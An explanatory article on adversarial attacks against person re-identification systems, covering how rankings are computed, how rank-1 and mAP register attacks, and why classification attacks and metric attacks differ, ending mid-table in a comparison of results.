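# Adversarial attacks on person re-identification: why attacking a ranking differs from attacking a classifier

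## How a re-identification system turns a photo into a ranked list

Person re-identification is the computer vision task of taking a photo of a person from one camera and finding photos of the same person from other cameras. It is mainly used in surveillance, where a network of cameras covers an airport, shopping centre or campus that no single camera can see in full. The photo that starts the search is the query, and the stored images are the gallery. Gallery images of the same person are true matches, and the rest are impostors. The system ranks the whole gallery by similarity to the query, with the most similar image first. An adversarial attack makes small, deliberate changes to an image to make this ranking wrong, for instance by moving the true matches far down the list. Most research on adversarial attacks concerns classifiers, which assign an image to one of a fixed set of classes,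 and its methods only partly carry over to rankings.

### One query, step by step

*Deep learning-based person re-identification methods* (Ming, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a working system as having two stages. First, a detector finds the pedestrians in the video frames and draws a box around each. Re-identification then works on the cropped boxes. Benchmarks supply ready-made crops, so most research begins at the second stage.

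The query crop $x_q$ goes into a neural network $f$, which turns its pixels into a feature vector $f(x_q)$. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network that many systems use as their backbone, this is typically a list of 2,048 numbers. The system computes a vector of the same length for every gallery image $x_i$, usually in advance, and then measures how far each one lies from the query's. The usual measure is the Euclidean distance:

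$$d(q,i)=\lVert f(x_q)-f(x_i)\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_k \big(f_k(x_q)-f_k(x_i)\big)^2}$$

The common alternative is cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two vectors:

$$s(q,i)=\frac{f(x_q)\cdot f(x_i)}{\lVert f(x_q)\rVert_2\,\lVert f(x_i)\rVert_2}$$

Many systems first scale every vector to length 1. The Euclidean distance $d$ and the similarity $s$ then satisfy $d^2=2-2s$, so the smallest distance goes with the largest similarity and both measures give the same ranking. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2015) relied on this equivalence in *Scalable Person Re-identification*. For a query at (1, 0), a true match at (0.8, 0.6) has similarity 0.8 and distance about 0.63, while an impostor at (0.6, 0.8) has similarity 0.6 and distance about 0.89, so both measures rank the true match first. Without the scaling, the two measures can disagree because the Euclidean distance also depends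 on the lengths of the vectors.

The system produces the ranked list by sorting the gallery images by their distance from the query. The position of a true match is therefore one plus the number of gallery images closer to the query. The ranking uses no threshold or decision boundary. A true match can drop in the list because its own distance grew or because the distances of impostors shrank.

Some systems add a re-ranking step. The standard method comes from *Re-ranking Person Re-identification with k-reciprocal Encoding* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017). Two images are reciprocal neighbours if each appears among the top $k$ results when the other is the query. The method compares two images' sets of reciprocal neighbours, converts the overlap into a second distance, and sorts by a weighted sum of the original distance and the new one.

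### Training, and the layer that the finished system drops

The network must be trained before its distances are meaningful. The training set consists of crops labeled by identity, and most systems use one or both of two losses.

The first treats every training person as a class. A last layer, the classifier head, turns the feature vector into one probability $p_k$ for each of the $C$ training identities. If the image shows person $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

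$$L_{\text{id}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{C} t_k\log p_k=-\log p_y ,$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct person and 0 for everyone else. Minimising it raises the probability of the correct identity. Distances between feature vectors appear nowhere in the formula. They usually come out useful all the same, since it is easier for one layer to separate 700 people if each person's images already lie close together.

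The triplet loss works on distances directly. It takes an anchor image $a$, a second image $p$ of the same person and an image $n$ of somebody else:

$$L_{\text{tri}}=\max\big(0,\; m+d(a,p)-d(a,n)\big)$$

The loss falls to zero once the other person's image is farther from the anchor than the same person's image by at least the margin $m$. If the margin is 0.3, the same person's image is at distance 0.8 and the other person's is at 0.9, the order is already right but the loss is still 0.2, so training continues to widen the gap. The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of images, and most are too easy to improve the network. A common remedy is to train on the hardest cases in each batch, matching each anchor with the same person's farthest image and the nearest image of anyone else.

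*A Review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (Asperti, Fiorilla and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice after training, which is to remove the last layer, the classifier head, and compute distances from the output of the layer before it. The head has one output for each person in the training set, but the system is used on different people. For a new passer-by, the most probable class would be the training person who looks most similar, which doesn't help anyone search a gallery. Re-identification is in this sense an open-set task, and Asperti and colleagues say the discrepancy between what the network is trained for and what it does in testing needs attention. Removing the head also matters for an attacker, because the standard attacks on classifiers work through its output.

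### How current systems are built

Convolutional networks dominated the field for years and remain common, both as global models, which represent the whole person with one vector, and as part-based models, which compute separate features for regions of the body or image. According to Asperti and colleagues, the recent trend is towards vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and represent each patch by a vector called a token. In every layer, self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the others, so information from the shoes can directly affect the token for the shoulder, whereas a convolution combines only neighbouring regions. One extra token gathers information from the whole image. The basic form of TransReID, the first re-identification model built on a pure transformer, uses this global token for identity. Vision transformers need a lot of data and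 tend to overfit small datasets.

Re-identification systems use vision-language models, which process images together with text, in two ways. In the first, text only helps shape the feature vectors. According to *CILP-FGDI* (2025), CLIP-ReID builds on CLIP, a model trained to match images with descriptions, and places images and text in one shared feature space. Most systems of this kind still retrieve images by searching for the nearest vectors, without using a language model to process the query.

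On the second route, the vision-language model takes part in the search. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026) had two specialised networks rank the gallery. When the networks' first choices disagreed, a general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-27B, ranked the candidates from their merged shortlists. The test used CHIRLA, a benchmark of 22 people recorded in changing clothes by seven indoor cameras over seven months. Average rank-1, the share of queries whose top-ranked gallery image is a true match, rose from 51.4% for the better network to 64.4%. Scanning a whole gallery this way would take far too much computation, so the model gets at most 16 candidates. In 9% of the disputed queries, the right person was not among them, so no reordering could have put a true match first. An attack that pushes true matches off the shortlist would have the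 same effect, so the distances between feature vectors matter in these systems as well.

The choice of a clothing-change benchmark is significant because accuracy is already close to saturation where people keep the same clothes, as in the four benchmarks below. Where clothes change, results are still poor and erratic. SapiensID, one of the two networks in the study, reaches a mean average precision (mAP, a score that depends on the positions of all true matches) of 72.6% on one such dataset and 17.8% on another.

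### The benchmarks

Three of the four standard datasets have a fixed division into training, query and gallery images.

| Dataset | Cameras | Training identities | Training images | Queries | Gallery images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 6 | 751 | 12,936 | 3,368 | 19,732 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 8 | 702 | 16,522 | 2,228 | 17,661 |
| MSMT17 | 15 | 1,041 | 32,621 | 11,659 | 82,161 |

Market-1501 comes from six cameras in front of a supermarket at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Papers differ on whether 750 or 751 of its 1,501 people belong to the training set, probably because Zheng, Shen and colleagues gave 750 for training and 751 for testing when they introduced the dataset. The dataset's page, Zheng Lab's *Market-1501 Dataset*, lists 750 people in the query folder. Every test person has at least one query, so 751 remain for training. *Unlabeled Samples Generated by GAN Improve the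 Person Re-identification Baseline in vitro* (Zheng, Zheng and Yang, 2017), co-written by the original paper's first author, also gives 751. The number of training people sets the size of the classifier head, but the difference of one affects no result.

The gallery folder of 19,732 images includes false detections, which stay in the ranking as distractors and can lower the score. It also includes "junk" images, which the evaluation ignores. Images from the query's own camera are treated as junk, so only matches from other cameras count toward the score. Each query has 14.8 such matches on average.

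Sources disagree on the size of CUHK03, a dataset from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Zhong and colleagues count 14,096 images of 1,467 people, each photographed by two cameras, while Ming and colleagues give 13,164 images of 1,360 people. The older protocol tests on 100 people at a time and averages over 20 random splits. Zhong and colleagues introduced a single split with 767 people for training and 700 for testing. Results from the two protocols are not comparable.

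MSMT17 is the largest of the four, with 4,101 people recorded by indoor and outdoor cameras in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Person Transfer GAN to Bridge Domain Gap for Person Re-Identification* because earlier datasets had too few people and cameras, and most covered a single scene with little change in lighting. They also pointed out that models do badly on datasets other than the one they trained on, a separate problem that a larger dataset does not remove. For example, a model trained on CUHK03 scored a rank-1 of 2.0% on PRID, a small outdoor dataset. Newer models transfer better, but Asperti and colleagues still consider generalisation to new settings the field's major problem.

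The images in DukeMTMC-reID come from DukeMTMC, video of about 2,000 people, mostly students, recorded on Duke University's campus in 2014. Harvey (2021), in *Duke MTMC Dataset*, traced its use to surveillance companies and military research institutes in China, among others. The dataset came down in spring 2019 after that investigation and one by the Financial Times. Carlo Tomasi, one of its creators, apologised in a letter to the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle (*Video analysis research at Duke*, 2019). The group had recorded outdoors and released the data without protections, both against the guidance of the university's ethics board. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, could no longer find the original, but two derived datasets with its images were still available. In a sample of a fifth of the citing papers, they counted 73 uses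 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives in papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawal. Many results on attacks come from this dataset, so it is hard to discuss the literature without them.

### Perturbations and how to compute them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model's output wrong. A perturbation budget, ε, usually limits its size by capping how much each pixel value may change, though all of them may change at once. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 5 is about 2% of the range. Some papers scale pixels from 0 to 1 instead, where a budget of 0.25 corresponds to 64 on the larger scale, so a value of ε means little unless the scale is given.

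Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes can have such a large effect. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. A Market-1501 crop of 128 by 64 pixels in three colours has $n=24{,}576$ values, so a budget of $\epsilon=5$ can shift the sum by almost 123,000 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are about equal in size, its typical effect grows only with the square root of $n$, which makes it about 157 times weaker here.

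Neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work on them. Let $J(x,y)$ be the training loss of a classifier for image $x$ with true label $y$. For a small perturbation $\eta$, the loss changes by roughly $\eta\cdot\nabla_x J$, and the best choice within the budget moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

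This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It makes one backward pass through the network, as in training, but changes the pixels instead of the weights. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset, it produced error rates of 63% to 69% for budgets between 2 and 32, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

That the error hardly depends on the budget hints at the weakness of a single step. The gradient describes the loss only near the starting image, and a long step can overshoot. The iterated version takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

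$$x_{i+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big(x_i+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_i,y))\big),\qquad x_0=x$$

The clipping operator moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 255 (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the method, with steps that change pixel values by 1. It set the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon+4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, so a budget of 8 gives ten steps, enough to reach the edge of the permitted range. The method is called BIM or I-FGSM. Later papers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), often with a random starting point inside the budget. Another variant adds momentum, a running sum of past gradients that steadies the direction of the steps.

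All of these need the gradient, so they require access to the model's parameters, which makes them white-box attacks. A black-box attack doesn't have this access. It can, for example, compute the perturbation on a surrogate model that the attacker can inspect, then use that perturbation against the target.

Attacks also differ in their aim. A non-targeted attack on a classifier raises the loss for the true label, and any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label beforehand and lowers the loss for it, so the plus sign in the formulas becomes a minus. A ranking has no labels to choose from, so *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2019) defines the two terms by distance. Its non-targeted attack moves an image away from other images of the same person, and its targeted attack moves it towards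 images of somebody else.

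## How rank-1 and mean average precision register an attack

An attack that increases the distance between a query and its true matches does damage only if images of other people move above those matches in the ranked list. Most papers measure this with rank-1 and mean average precision (mAP), which researchers also use to compare systems under normal conditions. Both scores are still standard, for example in *ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Top-View RGB-Depth Camera (TVRID)* (2026).

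### Rank-k and average precision

Let $r_q$ be the position of the best-placed true match for query $q$, and $Q$ the set of queries. Rank-k is the share of queries for which this position is $k$ or better:

$$\text{CMC}(k)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}[r_q\le k]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Plotted against $k$, these shares form the cumulative matching characteristic (CMC) curve, which never falls and starts at rank-1. Only the highest-ranked true match counts, however many others the gallery holds. According to *Person Re-identification* (2016), that is acceptable when users mainly want a match near the top. But the curve cannot distinguish two systems that find the first match equally well but retrieve different numbers of the others. There is also no agreed way to compute it when a person has several gallery images, according to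 *Re-identification = Retrieval + Verification* (2020), so rank-k figures from different protocols may not be comparable.

Average precision (AP) takes every true match into account. Suppose a query has $R$ true matches at positions $p_1<p_2<\dots<p_R$. Down to position $p_j$, the list contains $j$ true matches among $p_j$ images, so its precision there is $j/p_j$. AP is the mean of these precisions, and mAP is the mean of AP over all queries:

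$$\text{AP}(q)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\frac{j}{p_j},\qquad \text{mAP}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\text{AP}(q)$$

AP reaches 1 only if all true matches come before every impostor.

Both scores exclude junk images from the ranking, such as true matches from the query's own camera, which are too easy to find. When Zheng and colleagues tested hand-designed features on Market-1501 in 2015, searches within a single camera had a rank-1 of 89% to 96%, while searches between different cameras averaged 13.7%. Junk images still appear in the list that an operator sees, so an attacked query can count as a rank-1 failure even when the right person is at the top of the screen.

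### Ten images, three true matches

In an example gallery of ten images, three are true matches. In the clean list they are at positions 1, 2 and 5, which gives an AP of (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5)/3 = 0.867. The table compares this list with three results of an attack.

| List | Positions of true matches | Rank-1 | Rank-5 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 2, 5 | hit | hit | 0.867 |
| One impostor placed on top | 2, 3, 6 | miss | hit | 0.556 |
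| First match kept, others sunk | 1, 9, 10 | hit | hit | 0.507 |
| All true matches last | 8, 9, 10 | miss | miss | 0.216 |

Placing one impostor on top moves every true match down one place. Rank-1 falls to zero for that query, although anyone who looks at the second image will find the right person. Sinking two of the three matches to the bottom leaves rank-1 unchanged but lowers AP more, so which attack is worse depends on the score used.

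Such reversals also occur in experiments, though the ones below are small. In *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2019) computed a single perturbation that works on any query, using either a classification attack or an objective that directly lowers an approximation of AP. They made both perturbations on a ResNet-50 and tested them on a different network, ShuffleNet, with DukeMTMC-reID. The classification attack removed slightly more of the clean mAP (31.0% against 30.3%), but the AP-based attack removed slightly more of the clean rank-1 (23.6% against 22.7%). In *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report results on the same dataset for a model trained to withstand attacks, with a budget of 10. The metric attack SMA left the model with an mAP of 13.3% and a rank-1 of 20.7%, while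 the metric version of I-FGSM left it with 12.1% and 22.3%. I-FGSM was therefore the stronger attack by mAP but the weaker by rank-1.

In both of Ding and colleagues' attacks, mAP lost a larger share of its clean value than rank-1 did. The same holds for the other weak attacks in their tables, but when an attack is nearly total, the two losses are almost equal. This is probably because the top-ranked true match usually scores well above the nearest wrong match, while lower-ranked true matches have wrong matches scoring just below them, so a weak attack would affect mAP first.

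The order of the two middle rows in the table also depends on how the evaluation computes AP. Zheng and colleagues define AP as the area under the precision-recall curve, where recall is the share of true matches found so far. A script that joins the curve's points with straight lines gives 0.428 for the list with an impostor on top and 0.478 for the list with two matches sunk, which reverses their order. Small differences in mAP between papers can therefore come from the evaluation code.

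### The worst score and the random score

The worst possible list still has an AP of 0.216, because even the last true matches add some precision when the evaluation reaches them. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, derived the minimum for $R$ true matches and $N$ impostors:

$$\text{AP}_{\min}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{i}{i+N}$$

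They recommend rescaling scores of this kind so that the worst ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1. On that scale, the list with two matches sunk scores 0.372 instead of 0.507.

A randomly shuffled list provides another reference point. For ten images with three true matches, its exact expected AP is 0.450. Many researchers assume that the expected AP equals the share of true matches in the collection, here 0.3, but Bestgen (2015) showed in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* that this is only an approximation, and a poor one for small collections. An attack that merely scrambled this list would leave an AP of about 0.450 on average. To get much lower, an attack must systematically push the true matches behind the impostors. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) also provides a formula for the variance, which helps judge whether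 a score differs from the random baseline by more than chance.

In a large gallery, the minimum AP and the AP of a random order are both close to zero. With 15 true matches among 19,732 images, about the size of Market-1501, the minimum AP is 0.04%, while a random order gives an AP of about 0.12% and an expected rank-1 of 0.08%. Zhou and colleagues list a white-box metric attack with a budget of 10 that cut the mAP of an undefended ResNet-50 from 78.5% to 0.18% and its rank-1 from 92.0% to 0.14%. The attacked system was hardly better than a random order, but the attack had not moved the true matches to the end of the list.

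### Why a classifier's error rate has no counterpart

An attack on a classifier either changes an image's predicted class or fails, so a natural success rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) reports an average success rate of 59.8% against seven defences for classifiers, but uses rank-1 and mAP for its test on re-identification.

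As Ding and colleagues point out, the output of a re-identification system depends on the gallery as well as the query. Suppose an attack on the query moves its only true match from distance 0.5 to 0.8 and leaves the distances to the impostors unchanged. If all impostors are farther away than 0.8, the true match is still first, and rank-1 and average precision (AP) don't change. If 40 impostors lie between 0.5 and 0.8, the same perturbation drops the true match from position 1 to position 41, and the query's AP falls from 1 to 0.024.

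Larger galleries tend to contain more such impostors. When Zheng and colleagues added 500,000 distractors to Market-1501, the mAP of their system fell from 18.7% to 10.9% without any attack, a relative loss of about 42%. The paper reports 69.7%, apparently because it divides by the lower score. The larger search was approximate, but this reduced accuracy only slightly. A perturbation that looks harmless in a small test can therefore look serious in a city-wide system.

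Success also depends on the attacker's aim, which may be to hide a person, make an impostor appear in a search for somebody else, or make the whole list useless. Some aims are harder to achieve than others. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, printed eyeglass frames fooled face recognition in up to 97% of attempts to avoid recognition but only 75% of attempts to pass as someone else.

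Rank-1 and mAP can change little or not at all when an attack succeeds. Bai and colleagues perturb gallery images rather than queries, as someone might do to hide in a stored database. Suppose an attacker alters only the true match at position 5 in the ten-image example and moves it to position 10. The image is now ranked last, the best result the attacker could get, but rank-1 does not change and AP falls only from 0.867 to 0.767.

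### Comparing models with different clean scores

A drop of ten points means little to a model with a clean mAP of 80% and ruins one that started at 12%. Studies that attack several models therefore often use a relative measure. One option is the share of the clean score that survives, $\text{mAP}_{\text{adv}}/\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}$. The other is the share lost, known as the mAP drop rate:

$$\text{DR}=\frac{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}-\text{mAP}_{\text{adv}}}{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

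The two always add up to 1. Ding and colleagues calculate the drop rate for each model, and do the same for rank-1.

In *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification*, Bian, Liu and colleagues (2024) used eight models trained on Market-1501 to search an unfamiliar dataset, DukeMTMC-reID. Before the attack, mAP ranged from 4.5% for MuDeep to 44.6% for PAT. The attack reduced MuDeep's mAP to 1.9% and PAT's to 23.6%. PAT lost more points (21.0 against 2.6), but MuDeep lost a larger share of its score (58% against 47%).

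To summarize an attack in one number, Bian and colleagues average the mAP of all models and then calculate the drop rate from the averages. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025) uses the same formula. It gives more weight to models with high clean scores, and in this test two of the eight models account for half of the total weight. This can change how the attacks rank. GAP, a method built to fool classifiers, has a drop rate of 38.7% and appears stronger than Mis-Ranking, which was built for re-identification and has 37.0%. Averaging the eight models' own drop rates instead gives 40.3% for GAP and 43.0% for Mis-Ranking. Both papers call their measure the mean mAP drop rate, which could describe either calculation, so readers have to check which one a paper used.

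Defences also complicate relative measures because they often lower the clean score, which is the denominator. The defended ResNet-50 of Zhou and colleagues has a clean mAP of 68.5% on Market-1501, ten points below the undefended model, and its mAP falls to 46.0% under the SMA attack with a budget of 10. This is 67% of its own clean score but only 59% of the undefended model's. Relative measures should therefore be reported with the absolute scores, since a model that drops from 80% to 40% has the same drop rate as one that drops from 20% to 10%, but only the first may still be useful.

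### What averages over queries hide

An mAP that falls from 80% to 40% could mean that every search has become half as good, or that half of the searches work as before and the other half find almost nothing. The difference matters a lot to someone who wants to evade one particular search. People vary a good deal in how easy they are to find. Zhou and colleagues calculated their model's mAP for each person in Market-1501 and found an average of 67.6% with a standard deviation of 22.7 points.

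The same change in ranking also affects AP more when a query has few true matches. If one impostor moves to the top of an otherwise perfect list, AP falls from 1 to 0.50 for a query with a single true match, but only to 0.84 for a query with 15. The number of images per person can therefore account for part of the difference in results between two datasets. Boyd and colleagues raise a related objection to averaging. The lowest possible score varies with the share of true matches, so equal scores on two queries can reflect different performance. In galleries as large as Market-1501's, this minimum is too small to matter.

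AP also ignores which camera recorded each true match, a flaw that *Heterogeneous Relational Complement for Vehicle Re-identification* (2021) identifies in the closely related task of finding vehicles. An attack could remove a person from the results of the only camera covering an exit and barely lower AP if the other cameras supplied most of the matches. A separate score for each pair of cameras, which Zheng and colleagues reported for their clean system, would reveal this.

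### Choosing a score for the attacker's aim

When an attacker wants to stay hidden from an operator, the relevant score is rank-$k$, where $k$ is the number of images the operator will look at. Rank-1 fits a system that acts on the top result automatically. If a person checks the first 20 images, an attack that only puts an impostor on top achieves little, and rank-20 will barely change. The same applies to systems that pass a shortlist to a second model, such as the one by Dominguez-Dager and colleagues, which passes at most 16 candidates.

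If an attack is meant to stop investigators from reconstructing someone's route through a building, mAP measures its success better than rank-1, because the route depends on finding many images from different cameras. mAP may still overstate the damage when one true match stays on top, since the operator can use that image as a new query. It also changes little when matches move deep in the ranking. Moving a query's only true match from position 1 to position 2 lowers AP by 0.5, while moving it from position 100 to position 10,000 lowers AP by less than 0.01.

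mAP is also suitable for an attacker who wants to make the system useless for everyone, provided the comparison is with the score of a random order instead of zero. Neither standard score measures impersonation, because both only track the true matches and ignore which impostor replaced them. The evaluation has to look up the position of the chosen person's images, for instance by calculating rank-k or AP as if they were the true matches.

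## Why changing the predicted class need not change the ranking

A classification attack needs a class to attack, and the person in a query doesn't have one, because the classifier head covers only the people in the training set. A network trained only with the triplet loss has no classifier head. Models that recognise a place from a photo also produce no class scores, so Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) attacked the ranking directly in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*.

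If a head exists, an attacker can reattach it and choose a substitute label. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018) did this in two ways in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*. They either lowered the probability of the training person ranked most probable by the head for the query, using FGSM or its iterated version, or raised the probability of the least probable training person. Such an attack can make the head confidently predict a different person while the search still returns the right person at the top.

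### Two conditions on the same movement

Let $f$ be the query's feature vector. For each training person $k$, the head computes a score $z_k=w_k\cdot f+b_k$, where the weight vector $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ come from training. The person with the highest score is the predicted class. A perturbation of the pixels moves the feature vector from $f$ to $f+v$. Class $b$ then overtakes class $a$ once

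$$v\cdot(w_b-w_a) > z_a-z_b .$$

The ranking has a condition of its own. Let $g^+$ be the feature vector of a true match and $g^-$ that of an impostor, and let the system rank by Euclidean distance. The movement changes the squared distance to any gallery vector $g$ by $\lVert v\rVert^2-2v\cdot(g-f)$. The term $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is the same for the whole gallery, so it has no effect on the order. The impostor overtakes the true match once

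$$2\,v\cdot(g^--g^+) > \lVert f-g^-\rVert^2-\lVert f-g^+\rVert^2 .$$

Both conditions measure how far $v$ extends in a fixed direction. For the label, that direction is the difference between the weight vectors of two people in the training set, while for the ranking it is the difference between the feature vectors of two gallery images of people who were not in the training set. The two directions need not match, so a movement can satisfy either condition without the other.

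Moving the query a long way may also leave the ranking unchanged. If the displacement $v$ is perpendicular to every difference between gallery vectors, all squared distances from the query change by the same amount, so the order stays the same.

The number of dimensions makes the mismatch worse. On Market-1501, the head of a ResNet-50 has 751 weight vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so at least 1,297 independent directions are perpendicular to all of them. Moving the features in those directions changes no class score but does affect the distances that decide the ranking. A metric attack can exploit these directions. A classification attack gains nothing from them but may still move the features along them by accident, because it controls only the pixels, and changing the pixels usually shifts many features at once.

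### An example in the plane

Suppose the feature vectors are two-dimensional and the head separates two people in the training set, A and B, along the line $y=0$, with A above it and B below. The query is at (0, 0.5), its true match at (0, −0.5) and an impostor at (1.6, 0.5).

The query and its true match show the same person but are on different sides of the line. This is not an error, because the person is neither A nor B and may look more like A from the front and more like B from behind, where a rucksack is visible. The true match is at distance 1.0 from the query and the impostor is at 1.6, so the clean ranking is correct.

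Both attacks in the table move the query by 1.2. The classification attack moves it straight down, which is the shortest way across the boundary. The metric attack moves it up, directly away from the true match.

| Query | Position | Predicted class | Distance to true match | Distance to impostor | Top result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 0.5) | A | 1.0 | 1.6 | true match |
| Classification attack | (0, −0.7) | B | 0.2 | 2.0 | true match |
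| Metric attack | (0, 1.7) | A | 2.2 | 2.0 | impostor |

The classification attack changes the predicted class but makes the search easier, because it moves the query almost on top of its true match, while the metric attack puts the impostor first without changing the predicted class. Kira and colleagues' objective is essentially the distance to the nearest true match minus the distance to the nearest impostor, plus a constant. The true match loses first place when the difference between the two distances rises above zero. In the example, this difference starts at −0.6, and the classification attack lowers it to −1.8 while the metric attack raises it to 0.2.

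The direction of the movement matters more than its length. Moving down by more than 0.5 changes the label, but no downward movement puts this impostor first, whereas moving up by 0.78 does. The shortest movement that puts it first is diagonal, parallel to the line from the true match to the impostor, and is only about 0.41 long, less than the distance needed to change the label.

The positions in the example were chosen to make the classification attack fail. If the true match were at (0, 1.5), it would still be at distance 1.0 from the clean query, but the same downward movement would raise that distance to 2.2, and the impostor, at 2.0, would come first. So a classification attack can disrupt the ranking, but whether it does depends on where the true matches lie relative to a boundary between other people.

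Bai and colleagues illustrate another way an attack can fail to change the ranking. The attacker alters both images of a pair, and both cross the class boundary, but they move in much the same direction, so the distance between them hardly changes.

### The two gradients compared

To find the pixel changes, an attacker works out how the objective depends on the feature vector and then passes the result back through the network. Zheng and colleagues compare the attacks at the level of the feature vector. Lowering the score of the most probable class means moving against its gradient:

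$$-\nabla_f\, z_{\max}=-w_{\max}$$

Raising the score of the least probable class means moving along $w_{\min}$. Both formulas simplify a little. An attack that lowers the logarithm of the probability, as in cross-entropy, moves along

$$-w_{\max}+\sum_k p_k w_k ,$$

which adds a pull towards every training person in proportion to their probability $p_k$. But the direction is still a mixture of weight vectors that belong to people who are not in the picture. The query's own features only determine the proportions. For an unseen person, the most probable class is the best of 751 wrong answers, and Zheng and colleagues argue that its weight vector is therefore a poor guide to what would harm the search.

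Their alternative, the opposite-direction feature attack, uses no classes. Let $u$ be the clean query's feature vector scaled to length 1, and $u'$ the attacked one. The attack minimises

$$J=\lVert u'+u\rVert^2=2+2\,u'\cdot u ,$$

so a lower $J$ means a lower cosine similarity between the attacked and the clean query. The gradient with respect to $u'$ is $2(u'+u)$. At the start, where $u'=u$, this equals $4u$, so the attack moves along $-u$: minus the query's own feature vector, where the classification attack has minus a stranger's weight vector.

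If the attack reached $u'=-u$, every similarity would change sign and the ranking would be reversed. For example, a true match at 0.8 would drop to −0.8, below an impostor that dropped from 0.1 to −0.1. The attack cannot reach $-u$ because ResNet-50's pooled features contain no negative numbers. Turning the query's vector away from $u$ still makes sense, since true matches are usually close to the clean query and the vector will tend to turn away from them too.

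The derivation omits that cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so only the part of $-u$ perpendicular to the current vector has any effect. That part is zero for the unchanged query, so an attacker who also differentiates the scaling step gets a zero gradient at the clean image and has to perturb it slightly first. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020), in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, add random noise for this purpose in their Self Metric Attack (SMA), which then pushes the noisy image's features away from those of the clean image.

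Attacks on retrieval systems now commonly target feature vectors rather than labels. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (2018) targets the neighbourhood relationships between images. *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN* (2019) describes the goal as pushing a feature vector away from both its original position and its original neighbours. The two attacks in the plane both end 1.2 from where they started, so distance from the original position alone would not distinguish them. In practice, maximising this distance often suffices, and the attacker needs no other images to do it. For example, a robustness test in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) maximises the squared distance between the scaled vectors of the clean and perturbed query, without access to the images being searched.

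### Bai and colleagues' comparison on Market-1501

Bai and colleagues tested a classification attack and a metric attack on a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy loss, the kind of model a classification attack should suit best. Both attacks used the iterated method, I-FGSM, to perturb gallery images with a budget of 5. The classification attack lowered mAP from 77.5% to 52.9%. The metric attack lowered it to 0.37% and raised the average distance between queries and their true matches from 0.80 to 1.42.

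More steps cannot explain the gap, because a metric attack with a single FGSM step already reduced mAP to 7.1%. The attacker's knowledge of the queries may explain some of it. The metric attack pushed each gallery image away from the queries later used to search for it, so the attacker had to know those queries in advance. A classification attack doesn't use them, so the experiment changes both the objective and what the attacker knows.

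Bouniot and colleagues tested SMA, a metric attack that uses only the attacked image, though they attacked queries instead of gallery images. With the same budget of 5 and 15 steps, SMA reduced the mAP of a similar ResNet-50 from 76.0% to 2.3% with Euclidean distance, and from 77.5% to 0.26% with cosine similarity. Metric attacks evidently do not depend on information about other images for their strength.

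### Zheng and colleagues' comparison, and a control with known classes

Zheng and colleagues gave every attack the query and the parameters of the network, again a ResNet-50 that summarises the whole person in one vector. The iterated attacks also share a step size and number of steps, but differ in their objective. The table gives the rank-1 on Market-1501 after each attack, compared with 88.6% on clean images.

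| Budget ε | FGSM, most probable class | Iterated, most probable class | Iterated, least probable class | Opposite-direction feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 67.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% | 53.6% |
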